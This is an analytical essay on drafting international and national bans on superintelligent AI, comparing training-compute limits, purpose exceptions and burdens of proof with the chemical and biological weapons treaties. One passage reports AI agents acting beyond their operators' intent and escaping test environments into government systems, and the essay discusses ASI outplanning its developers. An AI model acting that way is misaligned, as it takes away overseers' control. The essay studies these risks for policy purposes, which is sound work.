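Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that governments should regulate AI by "intended use and foreseeable effects" and not by the hardware behind it. They criticize American policy, which for several years treated the computing power used in training as a measure of danger. They think this misses the systems that armies actually use. Ukraine's forces, for example, run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. The chips they use are roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip. No plausible limit on training compute would cover these models, though it would cover a very large model used for something harmless.

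They take their alternative from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must review whether its use would be lawful, and the reviewers consider its effects and expected use as well as its physical make-up. By this standard, a model becomes a weapon when someone develops, modifies or deploys it to produce military effects. Such a rule should also last longer than a numerical limit on computation, since it would still apply if engineers could do the same work with a tenth of the computation.

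Foreseeable effect is easier to test in law than intention, because an investigator can ask what a competent developer would have expected to happen without having to establish what the actual developer intended. But Gupta and Reddie do not rely on purpose alone. They define weaponisation as either "intentional employment" of AI for harm or an "objective immediate capability" to cause it, because intent is hard to prove and waiting for it may mean acting too late. Under this definition, a system that can design new pathogens would count whatever its developer intended, while a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to recognise tanks would not.

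The word "or" makes this much stricter than the chemical convention. The drug company's model could design poisons after a small adjustment, so it may well count as weaponised even when used by toxicologists, whose legitimate work the definition is partly meant to protect. Under the convention, their lawful purpose would have been enough to exempt it. Gupta and Reddie make a good case against relying on computing power, but by their own definition purpose alone is not a sufficient test, even for ordinary weapons.

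### Harm that does not depend on intent

A ban based on purpose works only where the worst harm comes from people who intend it. The chemical convention lets a waterworks keep tonnes of chlorine, a poison, because it is fairly safe when nobody means to use it as a weapon. Chemicals kept for peaceful purposes can still leak, as in 1984, when gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The treaties leave such accidents to safety law, and governments tolerate the risk because even a terrible leak eventually stops.

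Sobel rejects that assumption for ASI. Before presenting his bill, he argued in PoliticsHome that ASI would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield, and as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else. If he is right, a laboratory that builds ASI to cure disease creates the same danger as one that builds it for conquest, and exempting the first for its good purpose would defeat the ban.

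Scher and colleagues explain why a developer's good intentions might not carry over into an AI system. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in a new situation. Developers also can't simply edit the numbers to give the model a chosen goal. When a weak model behaves badly, its developers notice and try again, but they might not get the chance to correct a system that could outplan them.

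Some evidence supports the earlier steps of this argument. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that during the summer AI agents, which carry out tasks over hours or days with little supervision, had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported the incidents. In each case the operators had set a task, and the agent alone decided how to do it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that agents have broken out of test environments and entered government systems. These incidents show that a lawful purpose doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take control from people altogether, and Scher and colleagues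 acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely that is.

How much purpose matters therefore depends largely on whether anyone can learn to control ASI. Miotti's treaty would let an international agency lift the cap if it obtained compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. Purpose would then matter again, perhaps more than ever, because a government could use a superintelligence it could control as an extremely powerful weapon. Until then, a drafter who accepts the argument has to write the ban without exempting work done with good intentions.

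A purpose clause could forbid work meant to build ASI, as ControlAI's draft does, instead of work meant to do harm. That would cover a company that announces a plan to build ASI for everyone's benefit, but not people who build it by mistake. Scher and colleagues make this point by comparison with the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They note that this wording does not try to stop anyone from making such a laser by accident. They want an ASI treaty to prevent accidents too, because nobody knows in advance where the point of no return lies, so their Article I also covers work that merely advances towards ASI. ControlAI's recklessness offence is similar. Both rules concern risk, and a developer could break either while pursuing a purpose that most people would admire.

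None of this undermines a ban on building AI to design weapons or attack computers. In these cases the harm comes mostly from hostile use, so a lawful purpose is a good reason to permit the work. A list of new nerve agents hurts nobody until someone makes one, so a toxicologist can keep it safely, just as a waterworks can keep chlorine. This argument is strongest for models that only answer questions or propose molecules. It is weaker for an agent that can break into computers unaided, because the agent may attack a system its operator never meant it to touch. A contractor that owns such an agent would need to follow safety rules as well as have an honest purpose. Paragraphs 2(a) and 2(b) of the specimen could still be based on purpose, even if the ban on ASI needed a different basis.

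## How permitted purposes are drafted

The specimen clause names three banned purposes and permits all others, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes, so someone who holds a toxic chemical for an unlisted purpose has no defence. A drafter who lists permitted purposes has to decide whether to stop at the named uses or add a phrase such as "other peaceful purposes", which leaves room for uses nobody has thought of. An exception can depend on the purpose of the work, who does it or how much of it they do. It can apply automatically, so that people judge for themselves whether they qualify, or only after an official has agreed.

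### The four groups in Article II.9

Article II.9 of the convention, on the OPCW's website, sorts permitted purposes into four groups. No one can add a fifth without amending the treaty, but the first group is itself open-ended. It covers "industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes". A company that finds a new use for a toxic chemical can rely on the last three words. The word "other" also limits the words before it, because it implies that the named activities count only when they are peaceful. A laboratory that designs nerve gas shells therefore can't call its work research and claim the exception. (Nuclear law goes further and treats peaceful use as a right.)

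The second group covers protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. The work must be "directly related" to protection, as when an army tests gas masks or a fire service tests protective suits. These tests may require small amounts of the toxic chemicals, so this exception permits some of the same chemistry as a weapons programme.

The third group is military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. Some rocket fuels are very poisonous, and an army may keep them because it burns them for thrust. Armies have no exemption as such. Whether they may keep a chemical depends on which of its properties they want to use.

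The fourth group is law enforcement, "including domestic riot control". It is the only group that lets officials deliberately use a chemical's toxicity to disable or kill people. The treaty does not define law enforcement, and governments and lawyers have argued about this exception since the 1990s.

### Tear gas in howitzer shells

The argument began with tear gas, a riot control agent. The convention defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its Schedules that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Its parties promise not to use them as a method of warfare. In April 1994 Stephen Ledogar, an American disarmament ambassador, told the Senate that the agents themselves did not count as chemical weapons.

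The lawyers Abram Chayes and Justin Smith and the biologist Matthew Meselson disagreed with the official reading in a statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They pointed out that this reading would let a government build and test a large stock of howitzer shells full of tear gas as long as it never fired them in war. They argued that tear gas meets the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical because it temporarily disables people, so it has to pass the same test as chlorine.

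They then checked the shells against each of the four groups. No factory, farm or hospital needs tear gas in howitzer shells. An army might want a few to train troops to work in contaminated air, which is a protective purpose, but it would not need a stockpile. The only obvious military use is to fire them at an enemy, which the third group excludes. The police have no legitimate use for a howitzer. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon, although the same tear gas in a police force's hand-held canisters would be lawful.

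A government fighting rebels might also describe the war as law enforcement. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* warns that policing, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict can be hard to tell apart. Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed that nothing should count as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a banned method of warfare. The specimen AI clause needs a similar rule for developers with two purposes at once. To avoid encouraging self-serving claims about intentions, Chayes, Meselson and Smith also wanted to ban any use of toxicity against enemy combatants, a test based on the target instead of the purpose.

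### The Moscow theatre siege

The harder dispute concerns incapacitating agents, drugs that act on the brain to make people drowsy or unconscious. In October 2002 Chechen attackers took about 830 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a chemical, apparently a derivative of the opioid fentanyl, and stormed the building. They killed all the attackers and rescued hundreds of people, but the chemical killed about 130 hostages. Fidler (2005), in *The meaning of Moscow*, puts the death rate at 16 per cent, more than twice that of lethal gases on First World War battlefields.

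Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed a rule eight years earlier that would have barred the police from using this chemical. It allowed only riot control agents for law enforcement, except in executions, where a state could use any chemical outside Schedule 1. Their main reason was that nobody abroad could examine a government's claims about the new disabling chemicals that several governments were developing. These chemicals were unlikely to be on any Schedule, and the treaty makes a government name the chemicals it keeps for riot control but not those it keeps for other police work.

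Fidler thinks it is wrong to read the law enforcement exception as covering only riot control agents. Executioners already use other chemicals, so the exception must extend further. The general purpose criterion also refers to toxic chemicals of every kind. The rules on Schedule 1 leave out law enforcement, but those on Schedules 2 and 3 do not, which suggests that the police may use some listed chemicals, and these are by definition not riot control agents. Fidler also argues that other governments acquiesced in what Russia did, and that how states behave under a treaty is evidence of what it means.

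Fidler has the better argument about the text. Chayes and his colleagues had to add a separate exception for executions, which suggests that their general rule was too narrow. The point about state practice is weaker, and Fidler concedes that one incident cannot settle the question.

Fidler still strictly limits the exception through the types-and-quantities test. The harder a chemical's effects are to control, the less it suits police work. If officers can control neither the dose nor the conditions of exposure, they may use the chemical only in an extreme emergency, after less dangerous methods have failed, and they must arrange immediate medical care. Fidler thinks the Moscow siege was such an emergency. In any other situation, police would have to control the dose, which would require having the person in custody, and human rights law forbids drugging prisoners against their will in almost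 all circumstances.

The weakness of this solution is that a government that may use a drug once in a decade needs to have it ready, so it could develop, test and store the drug for years for a siege that might never happen. An inspector could not easily tell this stock from an army's. The rule that Chayes and his colleagues proposed is cruder, but a toxicologist can check it because it depends on how quickly the chemical's effects wear off. Under the emergency rule, the government that owns the chemical would judge whether an emergency is extreme enough.

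### The 2021 decision

The parties took 19 years to agree on a collective response. On 1 December 2021 they voted 85 to 10 to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which treats the "aerosolised use" of these chemicals as inconsistent with law enforcement. More than 50 countries had submitted the draft, according to Switzerland's speech in support, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). The American government took part in the effort partly out of concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes, according to its *Condition 10(C) Report*.

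The decision rests on advice from the OPCW's scientists, who had found that these drugs can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because they spread unevenly, people react to them differently and the police need them to work fast. Fidler made a similar point about control, but the parties turned it into a general rule with no exception for emergencies.

The decision closes only a narrow gap. It leaves other permitted purposes alone, so hospitals can go on using fentanyl, and it covers only aerosols, so it does not affect lethal injections. The parties added that a device specifically designed to harm people by releasing these drugs as an aerosol is a chemical weapon, so inspectors can look for such devices before anyone uses them. They did not settle how tear gas may be delivered. The *NGO Statement on Regulation of Law Enforcement Use of Toxic Chemicals* (2021) describes a system used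 that May to fire tear gas and stun grenades at peaceful protesters, and asks the OPCW to determine which delivery methods the treaty prohibits.

A Russian paper quoted in Dando (2020) called instead for defining terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and then formally amending Article II. TASS reported that after the vote Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said about 10,000 such substances existed, with uses in farming, medicine and other fields. This complaint isn't very convincing, because the decision restricts only law enforcement and doesn't affect farmers or doctors. The argument for a formal amendment is stronger, because a government that voted against an interpretation can deny that it ever agreed to it, which is harder to do with an amendment it has ratified.

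### What a limit on amount adds

The negotiators added stricter limits to the four groups for the most dangerous chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* restricts Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. It omits industry, farming, police work and the phrase "other peaceful purposes". Even for permitted purposes, a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

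Within the national limit, the rules become stricter as the amount rises.

| Place of production | Purpose | Yearly production | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 grams | No declaration or international inspection |
| Other approved facility | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 100 grams to 10 kilograms | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
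| One approved facility for protective work | Protective | Up to 10 kilograms | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
| The country's single small-scale facility | Any of the four | Within the national limit | Government approval, declaration and inspection, and limits on equipment |

A university may make 50 grams of mustard gas to study burns without reporting it to the OPCW, but a defence laboratory that makes the same amount to test protective suits must declare it, probably because defensive work looks so much like weapons work. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. These limits prevent even a dishonest government from quickly converting the plant to mass production.

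These limits work even when the stated purpose is a lie. Inspectors at the small-scale facility mainly check that the government has declared its production correctly and stayed within the one-tonne limit, and they can do this without deciding whether its scientists are sincere. The national limit also discourages splitting the work among many laboratories, because about 10,000 of them making just under 100 grams each would use up a country's whole allowance.

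The MIRI draft has no such total for computing power. It would let anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster an owner could keep outside a monitored facility, would reach that amount in about a week. An owner who ran the chips all year, starting each week from the previous week's model, would put roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP into a single model, fifty times the limit. An official could argue that this was one long training run, but the articles on definitions and training have no express rule for adding the runs together.

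### What an AI developer could plead

Suppose a medical company wants to train a model to diagnose illnesses from patients' notes. Training the model's 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company's engineers have also found a new method that cuts the training cost by a third.

The training run is three times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, so the company would need permission under Article IV.4, which lets the agreement's technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else "deemed safe" by its director-general. The United States and China could each veto an exception. The company could argue that its model is medical technology, but it would have to do so beforehand, because the draft assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build ASI. "Deemed safe"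 is at least as open as "other peaceful purposes", but it is less risky because the developer does not apply it. Article IV.4 also has no upper limit, which is a larger problem. The technical body could approve a medical training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas under the chemical convention no official can approve two tonnes of sarin.

The company's new training method falls under Article VIII, which restricts research that significantly improves how people train general-purpose systems. The article automatically exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, so the company could argue that its method is part of a medical project. However, a cheaper way to train a diagnostic model would probably work on a chatbot too, and the article states the exception in two different ways. Under one paragraph, the research must not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels".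 The next paragraph omits those words, so it is unclear whether the company would lose the exception if its method made a modest general improvement.

*Article VIII*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that ASI would cause human extinction, is stricter. It has no exception for applications. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models, called frontier models, if it would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts research into any kind of AI other than machine learning, so a hospital that experimented with a new type of hand-written diagnostic program might need to ask first. The hospital's medical purpose would not help it. It could only argue that nobody uses methods like its own to create frontier models, or try to persuade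 officials to class its work as "controlled", which means they monitor it, rather than "banned".

Clause 7(3) of ControlAI's draft bill removes defences instead of granting exceptions. A developer cannot plead that it had good intentions, that the research was a sideline, or that it followed a voluntary safety code. The medical company would not need these defences, because it could deny that it designed its work to develop ASI at all. But clause 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence. A developer charged with recklessness could argue that a reasonable person would take some risk to cure a disease, so the intended benefit might still count. The drafters could prevent this by extending the exclusion of good intentions to recklessness.

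An employee of the company would have a separate defence under clause 22, but only if they showed that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The prohibitions bind the Crown, so government laboratories get no special treatment.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more lenient toward governments. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. It also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a product goes on the market. The medical company could rely on this last exclusion until it tested its model in real-world conditions or began to sell it. If a firm sells the same system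 to an army and a hospital, the military exclusion does not cover the hospital's copy.

Such exclusions make sense in a law that is mainly about product safety, since other laws govern armies and a model that never leaves the laboratory has no customers to protect. In a ban on ASI, they would exempt a secret military programme and a company that built ASI for research but never released it. The MIRI draft makes a smaller concession for sensitive military and intelligence data centres, where inspectors would have less physical access and rely more on automated checks, but the same limits on training would apply. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see even this as unfair.

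### Redrafting the exception for applications

Of these exceptions, the one for applications in the MIRI draft seems the most useful and the easiest to abuse. Its examples include "scientific discovery", and a developer could argue that this covers discovering better AI methods. The condition about general capabilities is also hard to apply in time. Researchers would have to judge whether their own work met it, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A company could start a project in good faith and stop qualifying for the exception partway through without noticing.

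A tighter version could borrow the short list and the fixed amounts from the rules on Schedule 1:

> 1. A Party may permit work on an AI model for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling or any other application on the Technical Body's list. Research on AI itself and the design of AI chips are not applications.
> 2. This permission lasts only as long as:
>    (a) the model scores no higher on the Technical Body's tests of general ability than the best model in use when this Agreement took effect;
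>    (b) the total computing power used in all the model's training runs since then stays below the limit for that application, which no permission under Article IV.4 may exceed; and
>    (c) nobody uses a training method from the work to improve a general-purpose model.
> 3. A developer whose model exceeds the score in paragraph 2(a) must stop training it, secure it and inform the Technical Body within seven days. A developer who does so has not breached this Agreement.

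Paragraph 1 prevents a developer from passing off AI research as an application. Paragraph 2(a) replaces a prediction with a test that someone can repeat during training, and 2(b) covers owners who train a little every week. Paragraph 3 gives honest developers a reason to report unexpected results.

The new wording has drawbacks. A researcher with an unforeseen application would have to wait for the Technical Body to list it, whereas a chemist can rely on the phrase "other peaceful purposes". A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Paragraph 2(c) would be the hardest part to enforce, because a training method is an idea that an engineer can take to the next job. The medical company could use its cheaper method to diagnose patients if the limit for diagnosis were high enough, but it could not sell the method to a company that makes chatbots.

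## Who has to show what the work is for

A permitted purpose helps a developer only if others believe it. Suppose inspectors visit a government institute and find 20 litres of concentrated anthrax culture, which the director says the staff need for testing vaccines on animals. The inspectors can't verify this by looking at the culture. The outcome then depends on who has to produce more evidence (such as records of the experiments), who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive, and how strong the evidence has to be. In law, the side that would lose if the evidence stayed inconclusive has the burden of proof, and the required strength of the evidence is called the standard of proof. To convict, an English criminal court has to be sure that the accused is guilty, while a civil court needs only to find that a claim is more likely than not to be true.

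The answers don't all have to favour the same side. A treaty could require the institute to open its files but still presume it innocent unless the files prove a weapons programme.

### What "no justification" requires

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It does not specify whether the institute has to justify its 20 litres or an accuser has to show that there is no justification.

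In his commentary for the ICRC, Jozef Goldblat reads the article to mean that the holder must justify any production or stockpiling. But he thinks this duty is too weak, because the parties never agreed how much of any agent a lawful programme needs and don't have to declare what they hold.

Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, worries that the ordinary meaning of "no justification" lets a government keep an agent if it can offer any justification, however minor. An accuser would then have to rule out every possible excuse. On the loosest version of this reading, a vaccine trial that needed half a litre would justify keeping all 20 litres. That seems to go too far, because the treaty article also requires a justification for the quantity, and the trial does not explain the other 19.5 litres. Raxter's worry is more convincing for small stocks, because almost any research project could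 serve as an excuse for them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no rule that the holder must prove a permitted purpose, though its wording looks tougher on the holder. It counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended" for permitted purposes, and in many legal systems whoever relies on an exception has to prove that it applies. An accuser can avoid arguing about intentions by relying on the types-and-quantities test, which NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the convention, describes as an "additional objective element". The more important difference between the treaties is that chemical plants have to file declarations and admit inspectors, so an accuser has some facts to start from.

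International courts usually expect the state that alleges a fact to prove it, but they accept more indirect evidence when the other side controls the direct evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, decided in 1949, Britain sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because Britain could not investigate there, the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, since its coastal lookouts would have seen anyone laying them. A state accusing the anthrax institute could use purchases, equipment and building plans as circumstantial evidence in the same way.

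At the convention's review conferences, governments have repeated the words "no justification" without saying who has to show whether work is justified. Instead, they have asked parties to report each year on their relevant laboratories and biodefence programmes, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project explains. Reporting under these confidence-building measures is not legally binding, and for most of the convention's history fewer than half of the parties sent a report in any given year.

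In practice, governments have mostly judged their own justifications. Article I of the convention does not distinguish offensive research from defensive, as FAS's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* notes. The United States reads the convention in line with a White House memorandum of November 1969, which allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of germ agents that the country had to understand to plan defences. According to *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the memorandum did not specify which research that covered. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials said the work was defensive, and no international body had the power to check.

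A verification protocol might have changed this. One draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the protocol until 2001, would have made governments declare the general objectives of their biodefence work. The negotiators had not agreed whether these declarations should go back to 1925, 1946 or 1975. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance". *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the refusal to concern about companies' proprietary information. Both objections would come up again if governments asked AI companies to explain their work to foreign inspectors.

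### From suspicion to inspection

A government that suspects the anthrax institute can ask for a meeting of all the parties under Article V of the biological convention. Cuba asked for one after accusing the United States in 1996 of spreading *Thrips palmi*, a crop pest, from an aircraft. According to *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025), Denmark and the Netherlands replied that the convention did not cover insects. The parties met in 1997, and the officials in charge reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion.

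The next step is a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI, which must contain "all possible evidence". As Goldblat points out, few governments have the satellites and spies to collect it, and those that do may not want to reveal their sources. A permanent member can also veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting germ weapons programmes in Ukraine and asked the Council to set up an inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. In both cases the accuser failed, but the accused was not cleared either.

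The chemical convention imposes much heavier duties on an accused government. A government that receives a request for clarification has to answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other country's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. That requires the votes of 31 of its 41 members, so a suspected government can't easily get its allies to block an inspection.

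Suppose the suspected site is a pesticide factory. The inspected government must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but it can protect its secrets through what the convention calls managed access. Staff may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. If they keep inspectors out of a room, they must offer another way to resolve the concern. They may also insist that inspectors test samples only for chemicals on the Schedules and their breakdown products. That protects the formula of a new pesticide, but it could hide an unlisted poison, which the convention also bans.

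The convention therefore requires the inspected government to produce evidence, but it has no rule that the government is in violation if the evidence is unconvincing. The Executive Council decides, and the convention sets no standard of proof. Nobody knows how the Council would handle a doubtful case, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### Iraq and the missing anthrax

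The Security Council reversed the burden of proof for Iraq. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. A ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Any doubt therefore counted against Iraq, and a single permanent member could keep the ban in place with its veto.

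The reversal worked well at first. Iraq denied making germ weapons, but UN inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted it had produced germ agents for weapons.

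Proving that the weapons no longer existed was much harder. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few records. It obstructed later inspections, which led the United States and Britain to bomb it in 1998. Scher and colleagues cite that bombing campaign as a precedent for using force to enforce an AI agreement.

In November 2002 the Council tried again with Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to submit a full and accurate declaration. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all, but the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council in January 2003 that it had given no convincing evidence of the destruction. Iraq then proposed measuring traces of anthrax where its staff had dumped it. Blix warned that even a good measurement would be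 open to interpretation. He had also cautioned in February that weapons that were unaccounted for did not necessarily exist.

The United States and its allies invaded in March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

A reversed burden of proof can therefore work when the question is specific. Inspectors could ask what had happened to 17 tonnes of growth medium, and an honest government could have answered with invoices and hospital records. But no document could show that Iraq, a country of more than 400,000 square kilometres, had no anthrax hidden anywhere, especially after its government had lied for years. Resolution 687 also did not specify what evidence of past destruction would be enough. South Africa dismantled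 its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived, but it was in a better position because it opened its production records and sites to them, and they could check the records against the sites.

Bijl and colleagues suggest a milder way of using gaps in the evidence. They think malicious intent is "practically impossible to prove", so they would rate laboratories from 1 (safest) to 4 on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency. Missing safety plans, unexplained stocks and refusals of audits would raise the score. An average of 4 could justify a formal investigation without anyone having to accuse a government of making weapons.

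Averaging the scores is a weakness. A weapons laboratory might score 4 for technical risk and for secrecy but 1 for oversight and for negligence, because its managers keep excellent safety records. Its average would be only 2.5, and a poor public hospital with dangerous samples and bad paperwork could easily score higher. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations, and that poorer countries would need help to meet the standards. The ratings are more useful for choosing whom to visit than for showing what anyone intended.

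### Approval before training

The MIRI draft mostly avoids arguments about motive by requiring developers to get permission. Under Article IV, anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report it and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. Officials can ask for further documents. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. Officials can reject a run solely because the developer has not given them enough access to the data.

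A company that wants to train a model to read X-rays has to show what the code does, what the data contains and that every training technique is on an approved list. It doesn't have to prove its motives. These are specific questions about records the company has, so it is in a much better position than Iraq was when it had to account for its anthrax. However, Article IV does not require the inspectors to give reasons, and it sets no deadline for a decision, so any one of them can block the training by doing nothing.

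Article VII goes further by requiring owners to switch off their AI hardware if officials decide that their inspection methods cannot give enough assurance about how someone is using it. Even an owner with complete records could have to do this because the inspectors' technology is not good enough. This is hard on lawful businesses, but they can switch the chips on again when the methods improve.

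The draft also uses presumptions for trade. By default, officials would approve sales of AI chips between member countries and refuse sales to everyone else, but they could decide otherwise for a good reason.

The draft assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is aiming at ASI. This assumption is more severe, because Article II does not mention any chance to rebut it. It spares inspectors an argument about intent, but a university that underestimated the size of a training run and passed 10²² FLOP without reporting it could be treated as if it were aiming at ASI, just like a secret government laboratory.

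This matters because Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military attacks, on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but the Executive Council reviews them only afterwards. A government could therefore treat credible evidence of an unauthorised training run, together with the assumed aim, as grounds for an attack. "Credible" seems a low standard for that, since the claim that Iraq still had its missing anthrax was also credible before the 2003 invasion and turned out to be wrong.

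Inspecting a site might be harder than attacking it. A country facing a complaint has to reply within five days, half the time the chemical convention allows, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. But that decision needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. An AI agreement would do better to copy that rule and to require an attempt at inspection before any use of force, except in a real emergency.

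### Presumptions in a criminal court

ControlAI's draft bill relies on presumptions because a prosecutor may struggle to prove that a piece of research could have led to ASI. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved one of the listed "precursor" skills, such as breaking into computers, or is materially connected with such an improvement. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would see it as a meaningful increase. The clause doesn't say whether the accused can rebut the presumption.

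A second presumption covers whether the accused was reckless about that risk. "In the absence of evidence to the contrary", recklessness is established if the developer broke the safety rules that ministers must make under the bill and the breach had a material connection with the risk.

The security contractor whose model searches for software flaws might train a new version that breaks into test systems far more often, and its engineers might forget to filter the training data as the rules require. The test results would establish the risk, and the missing filter could establish the recklessness. The court would have to consider any evidence the contractor offered of other precautions. But if the contractor had no good records, the prosecutor might need no direct evidence of what anyone was thinking to prove an offence that carries a life sentence.

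Clause 22 puts a further burden on individuals. An engineer who helped with the contractor's work would have to show every part of her defence, including that she took all reasonable steps to avoid breaking the law. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, on a proposed treaty to punish individuals for chemical and biological weapons crimes, describes a simpler defence, under which it would be enough that the accused reasonably believed the conduct was lawful. This would protect a junior employee who trusted a plausible explanation from her manager, whereas under clause 22 a court could still ask why she didn't check it.

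British judges might read clause 22 less strictly than it is written. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a drugs law that required the accused to "prove" ignorance. Most of the judges thought courts should require the accused only to raise some evidence of ignorance, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the claim. They reasoned that making the accused prove it would threaten the presumption of innocence. Parliament could avoid the uncertainty by writing that rule into clause 22.

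The bill handles the strength of evidence better. It asks for more before a conviction than before an inspection:

| Decision | Evidence needed | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious offence, or none if the developer already has monitoring duties | Must open its premises, records and AI systems |
| Suspension notice | Reasonable belief in a past, present or likely breach, and in a material risk of contributing to ASI | Must stop the named activity for a set period |
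| Emergency direction | Reasonable belief that a precursor skill is near a dangerous level and that the order is necessary | Must stop or change the work for up to six months, renewable, even if it broke no rule |
| Conviction for developing ASI | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, with the help of the presumptions | Up to life in prison for a person, or a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of turnover for a company, whichever is greater |

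Companies that supply computing power would also collect some evidence of purpose. Those that ministers choose to regulate would have to record who uses their chips, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. This leaves a large gap, because a supplier that never asks about the purpose would not have to record it.

### Showing a purpose to the vendor

Some AI companies already ask customers to justify access to risky abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that loosens restrictions on its models for people who do defensive security work. Individuals can verify their identity, and businesses can apply for their teams. Anthropic has let vetted customers apply for exemptions from filters that block dangerous biology questions, since a vaccine researcher may have good reasons to ask them.

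In these programmes the customer has to produce the evidence and is turned down if the company is not satisfied. The company sets the standard, and a rejected customer generally has no court or regulator to appeal to. Rejection matters little to most people, because they can still use the ordinary model. It is more serious for an independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software but has no employer to vouch for her, or for a laboratory in a country where the company does little business.

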